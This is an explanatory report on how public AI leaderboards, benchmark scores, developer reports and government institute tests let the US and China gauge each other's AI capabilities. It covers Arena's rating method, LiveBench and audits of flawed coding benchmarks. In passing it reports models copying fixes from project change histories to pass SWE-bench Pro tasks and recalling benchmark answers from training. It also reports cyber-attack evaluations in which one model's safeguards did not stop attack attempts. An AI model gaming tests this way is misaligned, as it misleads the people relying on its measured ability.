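# Public AI leaderboards as a source of transparency between the United States and China

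## Benchmarks, leaderboards and declarations: the terms explained

Public AI leaderboards are tables on the open web that rank AI models by test results or users' votes. Together with the scores that developers publish and reports from research groups and government institutes, they let officials in Washington and Beijing, like anyone else, follow much of what the other country's models can do, with no need for inspections or a treaty.

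The published figures appear to disagree. In October 2026 Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models 3 per cent behind the best American ones, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Later that month Mantell and Stewart (2026), writing in *The Epoch Brief*, the research group Epoch AI's newsletter, looked only at cybersecurity. They placed the best model that anyone can download level with the top American systems of six or seven months earlier. Chinese developers lead in such downloadable models. In November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* warned that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. The same month the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, rejected the assumption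 that the United States has a safe six-month lead in cybersecurity.

People were already arguing about the size of the American lead in AI in June, when Axios compared two assessments. Stanford University's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased the lead, while David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, estimated it at six to nine months. Much of the confusion arises because sources use different units and test different things.

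### How a model gets a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which testers use to compare AI models. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks. Each gives the model a vulnerability in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model must turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for milestones it reaches on the way. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 32 per cent in July 2026, and GLM-5.2, from its Chinese competitor Z.ai, scored 24 per cent. Those results come from *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint report by the British government's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

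In the simplest kind of test, the tester sends the model a question and compares the answer with a key. Tests of agents, meaning models that work through many steps with tools, require the tester to make far more decisions. The two institutes used a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines for another part of the Kimi K3 assessment. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The testers gave the model initial access to the network and a limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), let it try ten times, and recorded how far it got. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack once.

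The test setup consists of the tools, the prompts, the token budget and the reasoning setting, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers. Changing any of these can change the score even though the model stays the same. A larger token budget can let an agent try another approach after one fails. A lower reasoning setting makes answers faster and cheaper but often worse, so Epoch AI lists OpenAI's GPT-5.2 separately at low, medium, high and extra-high reasoning.

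Safeguards also affect test results. American developers build safeguards into their closed models that make them refuse many hacking requests. UK AISI and CAISI tested those models with the safeguards off to measure the most they could do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A tester with an ordinary customer account would probably have met refusals from the American models, counted them as failures, and measured a smaller American lead.

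Training data can also distort a score. If a benchmark's tasks or answers are in a model's training data, the model may have memorized them and score higher without being any more capable. Researchers call this contamination. The usual protection is a held-out benchmark, whose tasks are not public, so models are unlikely to have trained on them. However, outsiders cannot inspect the questions and have to trust whoever keeps them.

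Developers can also train a model for a particular benchmark without seeing its answers. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, a newsletter essay from August 2026 about Z.ai's next model, describes companies buying training data for whichever benchmarks they trail on. This practice is hard to classify because the model does learn something, but it may be weaker outside the range of the test than a buyer would expect from its score. The essay accepts Z.ai's published scores as real but judges that GLM-5.3 is probably narrower than its leading American rivals.

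### From scores to rankings and indices

A leaderboard is a public table that ranks models by benchmark scores or by users' votes. The two methods measure different things. The ranking site Arena asks people to judge models' work and turns their votes into a rating. The Intelligence Index from the company Artificial Analysis combined nine evaluations in mid-2026, as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article on GLM-5.2, explains.

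A model's results can vary widely between evaluations, as Kimi K3's did. Within hours of its release in July 2026, the model ranked first on Arena's coding leaderboard, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. That month it also ranked third in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, while UK AISI and CAISI found it well below the newest American models at hacking. These results don't contradict each other, because voting on a web page that a model has built tests a very different ability from attacking a browser engine.

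A model's rank also depends on the other models listed, so it can fall without the model getting any worse. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 had dropped from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September because American developers had released newer models.

Even the scores may not be comparable over time. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index in the summer, while the leading Chinese model in late November, the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the meantime, according to Tom's Hardware, so the lower score is not evidence that Chinese AI had gone backwards.

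A capability index, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, is a single number that estimates a model's ability from its results on many benchmarks, since any one benchmark is narrow. UK AISI and CAISI build a similar scale for hacking ability, drawing on item response theory, a family of methods from educational testing. These methods use the record of which models solved which tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability together. A model that solves tasks most others fail gets a high estimate, even if it has not taken every test.

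On the institutes' scale, a lead of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, and a lead of *d* points multiplies them by 10^(*d*/400). For example, if a model solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points above it has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task about 91 per cent of the time.

Such an estimate is less certain when it rests on fewer results. The way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 limited the tests that the institutes could run, so they placed the model on the scale using ExploitBench alone and gave it a wider margin of error than the other models.

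### Score gaps and lags

The frontier is the highest capability that any known model has reached by a given date. The definition is limited to known models because developers also have models they have not released. Two measures describe how far a country or company is behind the frontier.

A score gap is a difference in points or per cent on a stated scale. The 3 per cent in Lea's report is a score gap on LiveBench, a public leaderboard, where the best American model scored 83.4 points and the best Chinese model 81.1. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8 per cent of the higher score.

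A lag expresses the distance in months, and interpreting it requires knowing how those months were counted. The most common method is to find an older American model of equal ability and compare release dates. The result can vary with the tasks tested. CAISI (2026) found GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In hacking, CAISI matched it with Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic released in February 2026, a lag of four months. UK AISI also found a four-month lag on short hacking tasks, but on longer simulated attacks it matched GLM-5.2 with a model from November 2025, a lag of seven months.

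Some writers instead measure the lag back from the day of writing, as Mantell and Stewart appear to do when they refer to models "from 6-7 months ago". Measured this way, the lag grows by a month every month until a better model appears.

How quickly the leading models improve determines how many months a gap in points represents. If they gain two points a month on an index, a model 8 points behind has a lag of four months. If they gain only one point a month, the lag is eight months. Epoch AI reports that since January 2026 the best downloadable models have been on average 8 points and four months behind the best closed ones. Converting Lea's 3 per cent into months requires the date on which an American model first scored 81.1 on LiveBench. That date could be well back in the spring or only a few weeks earlier, so a gap of 3 per cent and a lag of six months can both be correct.

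It also matters which models are being compared. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's parameters, the numbers that training produces. A closed model is available only through its developer's service. Both countries have developers of each kind of model. OpenAI has released an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, and Alibaba offers its Qwen3-Max only as a service. Commentators still often use "open-weight" to mean "Chinese", which was nearly accurate at the top of the rankings in 2026. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, while the average lag of open-weight models behind closed ones is four months. The two averages cover different models and periods.

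Any gap is out of date as soon as somebody releases a better model. Five weeks after Lea's report, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, announced that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from 166 for the previous version. That eight-point gain equalled the average gap between open-weight and closed models that year.

The dispute over cybersecurity now looks smaller. The House Homeland Security Committee relied on an American developer's September report that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model. Mythos Preview's developer had kept it from general release five months earlier, and that gap is close to Mantell and Stewart's six or seven months. The committee objects instead to the word "safely", because it holds that a lead of that length no longer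 protects anyone once a model of this kind is free to download.

### Informal transparency and declarations

A confidence-building measure is an arrangement between states, such as notification or data exchange, that is meant to reduce misjudgement without limiting what they may possess. States that distrust each other have long exchanged information in this way. For example, the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe, which the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact signed in 1990, obliged governments to send each other data about their armed forces. This exchange gave each side a clearer picture of the other's forces but did not limit them. Other articles of the treaty capped the number of weapons.

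Each government made a declaration in that exchange. A declaration is a statement of specified facts that one government gives another in an agreed format and on an agreed schedule. A hotline between two capitals is also a confidence-building measure, but it involves no declaration because neither government has to report anything over it.

Informal transparency is what rival states can learn about each other's AI from public sources that no agreement obliges anyone to provide. The line between this and a confidence-building measure is open to dispute. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) uses the older term broadly enough to include the sharing of evaluations and documents that companies publish about their own models, because most developers are not governments and measures that only governments could carry out would miss most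 of the field. Under a narrower definition, which requires a commitment by a state, a published score is not a confidence-building measure.

AI is unusual among technologies with military uses in how much of this information private firms publish for commercial reasons. High scores serve as advertising, and Lea expected the narrower gap to bring Chinese companies more customers. A company that releases an open-weight model to win users also lets any foreign government test it, whereas an army does not normally let a rival test its new missile.

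No known agreement requires the United States or China to tell the other how capable its models are. CAISI tests Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan, a domestic policy, directs it to. Either country could end its part of the arrangement without breaking a promise. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

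Four kinds of public source bear on the gap between the two countries:

- Developers publish self-reported scores, which they have measured on their own models, usually when they release them.
- Ranking sites such as Arena, LiveBench and Artificial Analysis compare models from many developers in one table and update it as new models appear.
- Independent indices, above all Epoch AI's, combine many benchmarks into one scale on which a researcher can follow both countries over several years.
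- Government institutes such as CAISI and UK AISI run their own tests, some of them on private benchmarks, and publish part of what they find.

It is unclear whether governments act on any of this. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that the American lead over China limits how far American companies can slow down. If he is right, the size of that lead is one of the more important numbers in AI policy. Yet when a researcher at the institute GovAI asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian recounts those conversations in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and argues that fear of losing a race shapes opinion more than benchmarks do, since China has consistently been months behind on the benchmarks.

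The remaining questions are what informal transparency between the United States and China has achieved so far, and what formal declarations would add when so much is already public.

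## What developers publish about their own models

Developers usually publish their self-reported scores in a technical report, a model card or a system card. Companies use these names loosely, and some documents combine two of the types.

A technical report explains how engineers built a model and how well it performs. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a 58-page report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), when it released its V4 models in April 2026. The larger model, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The report also describes how DeepSeek trained more than ten separate expert models in fields such as mathematics and coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all.

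A foreign government can use these details to estimate how much computing power the training took. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which for V4-Pro gives 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 10^25 operations. An analyst in Washington can compare this figure with estimates of China's chip supply, although the figure leaves out the later stages of training and all of DeepSeek's experiments. The author list is also informative, since TechNode (2026) reported that it had nearly 300 names and marked ten as having left the company.

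A model card is a shorter summary for people who want to use the model. It typically covers the model's inputs, scores, licence and known limits, so a foreign government learns mostly what a customer would. Some cards contain more. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes one in which Meta estimated that training had emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. An analyst who knew the carbon intensity of the local power supply could estimate the electricity used from that figure.

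A system card usually accompanies a closed model and covers both the model and the safeguards around it. Developers use it to report tests of dangerous abilities, such as help with hacking or biological weapons, and to explain why they consider the release safe. A foreign government learns from it which abilities worry the developer and how close the model has come to having them, but little about how to build the model.

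### National habits and the transparency index

A common view is that leading Chinese developers release their models' weights (parameters) and explain their training methods, while leading American developers keep their weights closed but publish long safety evaluations. V4 fits this description, since DeepSeek released the weights under the permissive MIT licence and the V4 report's table of contents has no section on safety. However, according to ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4*, the release went against a recent move away from open source among Chinese developers.

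The index by Wan and colleagues can be used to check this view against 13 companies. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point for disclosing a particular piece of information. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover its use after release. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed on 89.4 per cent of the points, and the companies could then contest the results. Seven companies prepared their own disclosures. The researchers gathered information on the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba, from public sources.

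The table gives the total scores of the nine American and two Chinese companies and the percentage of available points each earned on four topics.

| Company | Country | Total (of 100) | Model information | Training compute | Risks | Safeguards in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | US | 95 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Writer | US | 72 | 75% | 100% | 40% | 40% |
| Anthropic | US | 46 | 25% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
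| Google | US | 41 | 0% | 11% | 20% | 40% |
| Amazon | US | 39 | 0% | 11% | 40% | 60% |
| OpenAI | US | 35 | 0% | 0% | 60% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | 75% | 44% | 20% | 20% |
| Meta | US | 31 | 75% | 22% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | China | 26 | 75% | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | US | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | US | 14 | 0% | 11% | 0% | 0% |

The common view holds for model information, which includes a model's size and architecture. Both Chinese companies earned 75 per cent of the points in that category, while OpenAI and Google earned none. The view holds less well for safety, because American companies differed widely in how much they published about their safety evaluations. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed far more about risks than the Chinese companies did, but Google scored no higher than DeepSeek, and xAI and Alibaba both scored zero.

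Chinese openness also has limits. DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned only 17 per cent of the points for explaining how they acquired their training data. CAISI could later test V4 because its weights were public, but the weights do not include a list of the training data.

The American companies averaged 43 points and the Chinese companies 29, but that comparison is weak. IBM raises the American average, which would be 36.5 without it, and the Chinese average covers only two companies. Zhipu AI, now Z.ai, did not respond to the researchers' invitation. Companies that prepared their own disclosures scored considerably higher, and neither Chinese company prepared one. Wan and colleagues also acknowledge that some indicators may reflect Western ideas of accountability. The models are also old; the researchers scored DeepSeek on R1, its flagship in May 2025.

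The average score across all companies fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Some of that fall occurred because a few companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. But the researchers also replaced 55 of the 100 indicators and made others stricter, so the two averages are not fully comparable.

### DeepSeek's estimate of its own lag

In its technical report, DeepSeek placed V4-Pro at its highest reasoning setting above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks, but slightly below the newer GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek concluded from this that its development "trails state-of-the-art frontier models by approximately 3 to 6 months". The passage does not explain how DeepSeek calculated the gap, but GPT-5.2 came out four months before V4, which suggests that DeepSeek was comparing release dates.

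The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* describes this framing as unusual in a field where companies tend to emphasise the comparisons they win. That makes the statement better evidence than a claim of parity would have been. A company that has caught up will almost certainly announce it and has little reason to deny it, but a company that is somewhat behind may also claim to have caught up, to attract customers and investors.

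Some invented numbers show how much difference this makes. Suppose that 95 per cent of companies at parity would claim parity, as would 60 per cent of companies that are behind, and that the rest would admit to a lag. A reader who at first thinks parity and a lag equally likely should put the chance of parity at 61 per cent after a claim of parity (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.60)). After an admission of a lag, the same reader should put the chance that the company is behind at 89 per cent (0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05)).

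The argument is weaker if the company has something to gain from appearing to trail its competitors. A Chinese developer might want to avoid alarming the US officials who decide on export controls. There is no evidence that DeepSeek had this in mind, and it would struggle to understate V4's abilities for long when anyone can download the model and test it.

The admission is also better evidence that a lag exists than of how long it is. DeepSeek had every reason to choose a flattering estimate, so three months is probably close to a minimum. Outside opinion supports this. ChinaTalk's writers thought the lag felt longer than DeepSeek's estimate. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, considered the estimate broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months.

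DeepSeek's estimate covered only reasoning, although commentators often quote it as if it applied to the whole model. On agent tasks, DeepSeek reported that V4-Pro was level with the leading open-weight models and slightly worse than the best closed ones, but it did not convert the difference into months. The gap was much wider on factual knowledge. V4-Pro correctly answered 57.9 per cent of the questions on SimpleQA Verified, a test of short factual answers, compared with 75.6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

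### What the developer chooses

The Foundation Model Transparency Index shows how little outsiders can check. Twelve of the 13 companies it covers published capability scores for their models, but only IBM and the Israeli company AI21 Labs also published the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the benchmarks. Readers of most self-reported scores must therefore trust the developer's choices. The V4 report is more open about these choices than many, and it shows how much they can matter.

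DeepSeek's V4-Pro beat GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in programming contests, with a rating of 3,206 against 3,168 and 3,052. DeepSeek built the test from 114 contest problems. It also published results that showed V4-Pro well behind on factual knowledge. Nothing obliged DeepSeek to publish either result, and a report that covered only programming contests would have shown China in the lead.

How a developer counts results matters too. DeepSeek had human judges compare V4-Pro with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 Chinese office tasks, without telling them which model had produced which answer. It reported a "non-loss rate" of 63 per cent, which counts ties in V4-Pro's favour.

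DeepSeek's main table includes rival models only up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Handy AI's newsletter, *Model Drop*, compared V4-Pro with the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which were both out by 23 April. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Opus 4.7 scored 94.2 per cent and V4-Pro scored 90.1 per cent.

Developers leave some rivals out of their comparisons for practical reasons. DeepSeek left GPT-5.4 out of its tests on very long documents because OpenAI's service failed to answer many queries. It also left some entries blank for two Chinese competitors, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, because their services were too busy.

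DeepSeek ran its coding tests with its own software, which gave V4 two tools and up to 500 steps per task. When it tested V4-Pro on mathematics at the highest reasoning setting, it used a special prompt that asked for a rigorous proof as well as an answer.

The reasoning setting had the largest effect. On Apex, a set of hard competition mathematics problems, V4-Pro scored 0.4 per cent with reasoning off, 27.4 per cent on the high setting and 38.3 per cent on the maximum. GPT-5.4 scored 54.1 per cent, so it led by 16 points when V4-Pro ran on maximum and by 27 points when V4-Pro ran on high.

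### How public test sets wear out

Even a developer that makes every choice fairly can get a misleading score if the benchmark is faulty. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI introduced in August 2024, became a standard measure of programming ability. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a problem that programmers reported and fixed in an open-source project. The model receives a description of the problem and the code as it was before the fix, and must write its own fix that passes tests it isn't shown.

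Top scores on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 per cent over six months, so OpenAI investigated whether the models or the tasks were limiting progress. It published the results in February 2026 in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of these tasks.

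The most common fault was a test that rejected correct answers. In one task, the hidden tests called a function by a name that was not in the description, so a model that fixed the problem but gave the function another name failed. Other tests checked for work that was not part of the description.

OpenAI deliberately audited tasks that models found hard, so the 59.4 per cent does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. If those tasks are close to impossible, as OpenAI believes, a model that had never seen the answers would be unlikely to score much above 84 per cent.

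Models had seen some of the answers in training, because the tasks come from public software projects and developers train on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them referred to a later version of the software that included the required feature. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced original fixes or exact details of the problem descriptions for at least some tasks. OpenAI included no Chinese models, so the audit cannot show whether contamination favours one country.

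OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-bench Pro. It withdrew that recommendation later in the year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The best pass rate on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Researchers working with AI agents judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark is faulty.

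Faulty tasks can also raise scores, since some of the tests accept an incomplete fix. If only about 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, a model that passes 80.3 per cent must have passed some broken ones. Some models also copied solutions from the projects' change histories, which had already led Artificial Analysis to drop SWE-bench Pro from its rankings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

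OpenAI competes on these benchmarks, so it is not a neutral judge of them. Still, it published examples that others can check, and it reversed its own advice after its second audit.

Saturated benchmarks can make two countries look closer in ability than they are. In DeepSeek's table, V4-Pro, Kimi K2.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all score between 80.2 and 80.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, close to the practical ceiling. On SWE-bench Pro, Kimi K2.6 leads with 58.6 per cent, compared with 57.7 for GPT-5.4. That difference is about seven tasks, and OpenAI found at least 200 broken tasks in the benchmark, so the result is weak evidence of a Chinese lead in programming.

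## Public ranking sites

Ranking sites take many of these choices away from developers, because one operator compares American and Chinese models under the same rules. Two such sites supplied the best-known figures for the gap in 2026. Stanford University's AI Index took its 2.7 per cent from Arena, and Bloomberg Intelligence took its 3 per cent from LiveBench. The two figures are percentages of different things, so neither confirms the other.

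### How Arena turns votes into ratings

Arena began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became a company called LMArena. In January 2026 the company announced $150 million in new funding and, later that month, changed its name to Arena. It sells evaluations to AI developers, so the companies it ranks can be its customers.

Anyone can vote on the site. A visitor writes a prompt, and the site shows answers from two models side by side, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before choosing A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so voters cannot judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out. For the same reason, they cannot easily favour their own country's models.

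Arena then discards some of the votes. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), a filter for heavily repeated prompts removes about 10 per cent of the votes. Another filter removes conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its name, and a third removes users with statistically odd voting patterns.

The next step is to turn the remaining votes into ratings. At its launch the site used Elo, the rating system from chess, as Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, explained. It later switched to the Bradley-Terry model, which estimates all the ratings together from the whole record of votes. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, give the probability that model A beats model B as

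P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

where *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two models. A computer searches for the strengths that make the votes people actually cast as probable as possible. Arena publishes the results on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds by ten, as on the British and American institutes' scale for hacking. The formula for a model that leads by *d* points then becomes 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

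Suppose model A beats B in 64 per cent of votes, and B beats C in 64 per cent. Each win rate corresponds to a lead of 100 points, so A should lead C by 200 points and beat it 76 per cent of the time, even if no voter has compared the two. The site depends on this kind of inference because its votes are spread over so many pairs. On 22 November 2026 Arena (2026) listed 427 models and 3.1 million votes in its text ranking. There are about 91,000 possible pairs of these models, with an average of 34 votes per pair.

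Some models get many more votes than others. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. When the numbers were uneven, a new model could look stronger than it was. Arena gives less weight to pairs of models that appear often, which corrects the imbalance but leaves wider margins of error for models with few votes.

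People may also prefer an answer because it is longer or better formatted. Arena's "style control" adds such features to the Bradley-Terry model and estimates how much they sway voters, to separate their effect from the AI model's strength. In 2026 Arena began to correct for two more biases in votes from one part of the site. Voters there favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the one they had just been using.

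Arena calculates a margin of error for each rating and a "rank spread", the range of places a model could plausibly hold. Arena's *Ranking Method* treats two models as tied if their spreads overlap. In one table without style control that Arena published after March 2026, Xiaomi had the highest-ranked Chinese model, in 11th place with 1,491 points, plus or minus 9. Its rank spread ran from 5th to 24th. Headlines that give a model's exact place on Arena are therefore often more precise than the votes justify.

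### The AI Index's 2.7 per cent

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), concluded that the performance gap between the United States and China had "effectively closed". In March 2026 the top American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, led ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview by 2.7 per cent. That percentage is calculated from their Arena ratings of 1,503 and 1,464, a difference of 39 points.

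A 2.7 per cent lead on a score of about 1,500 points is about 40 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 40-point lead gives a win probability of 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.1)), or about 0.56, so voters would prefer the American model's answer in about 56 of 100 comparisons if they never declared a tie.

Unlike the win rate, the percentage lead is not meaningful, because the zero on Arena's scale is arbitrary. The formula uses only the differences between ratings. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, each model would win as often as before, but the American lead would fall from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent. If it subtracted 1,000 points instead, the lead would rise to 8.4 per cent.

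Percentages on this scale also make large differences look small. In May 2023 the best closed model led the best open-weight model by 174 points, which the AI Index gives as 15.2 per cent. That lead corresponds to winning 73 per cent of votes.

Whether a 56 per cent win rate means the gap has closed depends on the comparison. It is much closer to an even contest than to the 73 per cent of 2023. However, the best models from the four leading American companies, Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, were within 22 points of each other in March 2026, and the gap between the top American and top Chinese models was nearly twice as large.

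The AI Index is also inconsistent about whether China ever led. It reports in one place that DeepSeek "briefly matched and surpassed" the top American systems on Arena by February 2025, but elsewhere it gives DeepSeek-R1 1,400 points that month and OpenAI's o1 1,405. A five-point lead is practically a tie, since it means winning 50.7 per cent of votes.

Arena's mix of prompts may narrow the gap further. Many people ask chatbots easy questions, and when two models both answer correctly, the vote depends on taste. Arena classed only 5.5 per cent of its prompts as expert-level in November 2025, and found that these prompts separated models more sharply. A Chinese model could therefore be close to the American leaders in the overall ranking but further behind on the work that worries governments most.

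The languages of the prompts could have the opposite effect. Chiang and colleagues found that 77 per cent of conversations were in English and 5 per cent in Chinese, although those figures date from January 2024. With that mix, any advantage Chinese models have in Chinese would do little to raise their overall rankings.

### Private testing and unequal exposure

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether developers competed on equal terms on Arena. The researchers combined several datasets totaling 2 million battles, as Arena calls its comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Several of them disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a Canadian company with its own models on the site.

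Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants that Meta tested before it released Llama 4, and they also named Google, OpenAI and Amazon as major beneficiaries of private testing. A developer could test many variants, release the one with the highest rating and leave the other ratings unpublished.

Testing several variants of a model and keeping the best score can raise a rating even if all the variants are equally good, because one of them will score higher by chance. Estimates of the effect differ. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical rebuttal, reports that testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation by Singh and colleagues. Arena's *Our Response* put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argued that the gain fades as new votes arrive.

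Most of the difference comes from assumptions about how much the variants' scores vary. The best of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 100 points requires a standard deviation of about 54 points. Arena simulated identical variants, whose scores differ only by luck. Its 11-point gain implies a standard deviation of about 5, similar to the random error that remains after 3,000 votes.

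Real variants are unlikely to be identical, since developers test them to find out which changes people like. If one variant has a friendlier style that voters prefer, it will keep its advantage however many new votes are cast. Arena considers this a benefit, because the site has helped a developer find its best model. Singh and colleagues see a risk that developers will tailor their models to Arena's voters without making the models more capable. Both can be right, depending on whether a reader wants to know which model people prefer or which country has the more capable AI.

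The American lead was 39 points in March 2026. The lower estimate, a gain of 11 points, would be more than a quarter of that lead, and the higher estimate, 100 points, would be more than twice it.

Developers also had unequal access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 per cent of all Arena data and Google 19.2 per cent, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7 per cent. The data are useful for training because they show what users ask and which answers they prefer. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent.

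Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that an AI model judges the answers, so the experiment does not show that a rating from human voters would rise as much. The objection is fair, but ArenaHard's questions come from Arena's users, and the experiment does show that their prompts are predictable enough for a developer to train for them.

Another dispute is mostly about definitions. Arena said the researchers had put the share of open models at 8.8 per cent when it was actually 40.9 per cent. The published paper gives 8.9 per cent for fully open-source models, whose developers release more than the weights, and counts open-weight models separately. Together, the two groups make up 38.6 per cent, close to Arena's figure.

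Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had retired 205 of the 243 models without notice, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Of the models retired without notice, 64 per cent were open-weight or fully open-source. A retired model collects no new votes, so its rating is based on older opponents and prompts, which the researchers argue makes the ranking less reliable.

These practices probably enlarged the American lead on Arena, because the companies that Singh and colleagues identified as testing models privately were American, while the leading Chinese developers mostly released open-weight models. The study grouped models mainly by licence and not by country, so this is an inference.

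Arena denied favouring anyone. It said that it had published its testing policy in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself since January 2025. The software developer Simon Willison complained that Arena's first public replies did not address the selective publication of scores, which he considered the most interesting point in the paper.

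The site has changed some of its rules since then. Since September 2025 it has marked a rating as preliminary if it is based on votes cast before the model's release, until enough new votes come in. It also keeps a public list of retired models. In September 2025 the site still showed high-rated models to users more often than others (LMArena, 2025). By April 2026 each model's chance of being shown was "typically uniform", according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), although new and leading models could still appear more often.

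Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena's later policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets a developer test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before the test ends.

That policy also now limits the ranking to models "generally available to the global public", whereas the April version required only that they be available to the public. If Beijing restricted foreign access to China's best models, as it has reportedly considered, those models would no longer qualify, and Arena would show a wider gap between American and Chinese models than really existed.

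### LiveBench and a shrinking percentage

LiveBench tests models on questions with known answers in areas such as mathematics, coding and reasoning, and a program marks the replies instead of voters. Its maintainers regularly add questions based on recent material, which makes contamination less likely. The overall score is an average across the subject areas, with a maximum of 100. A score of zero means that a model earned no points, so a percentage difference between two scores has a clearer meaning than on Arena.

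Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial data company Bloomberg, has reported that the AI gap between the United States and China is narrowing rapidly. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, it put the gap at 15 per cent early in 2026, 9 per cent in May and 3 per cent in its October report. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) adds a figure of 6 per cent for June and an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous 12 months.

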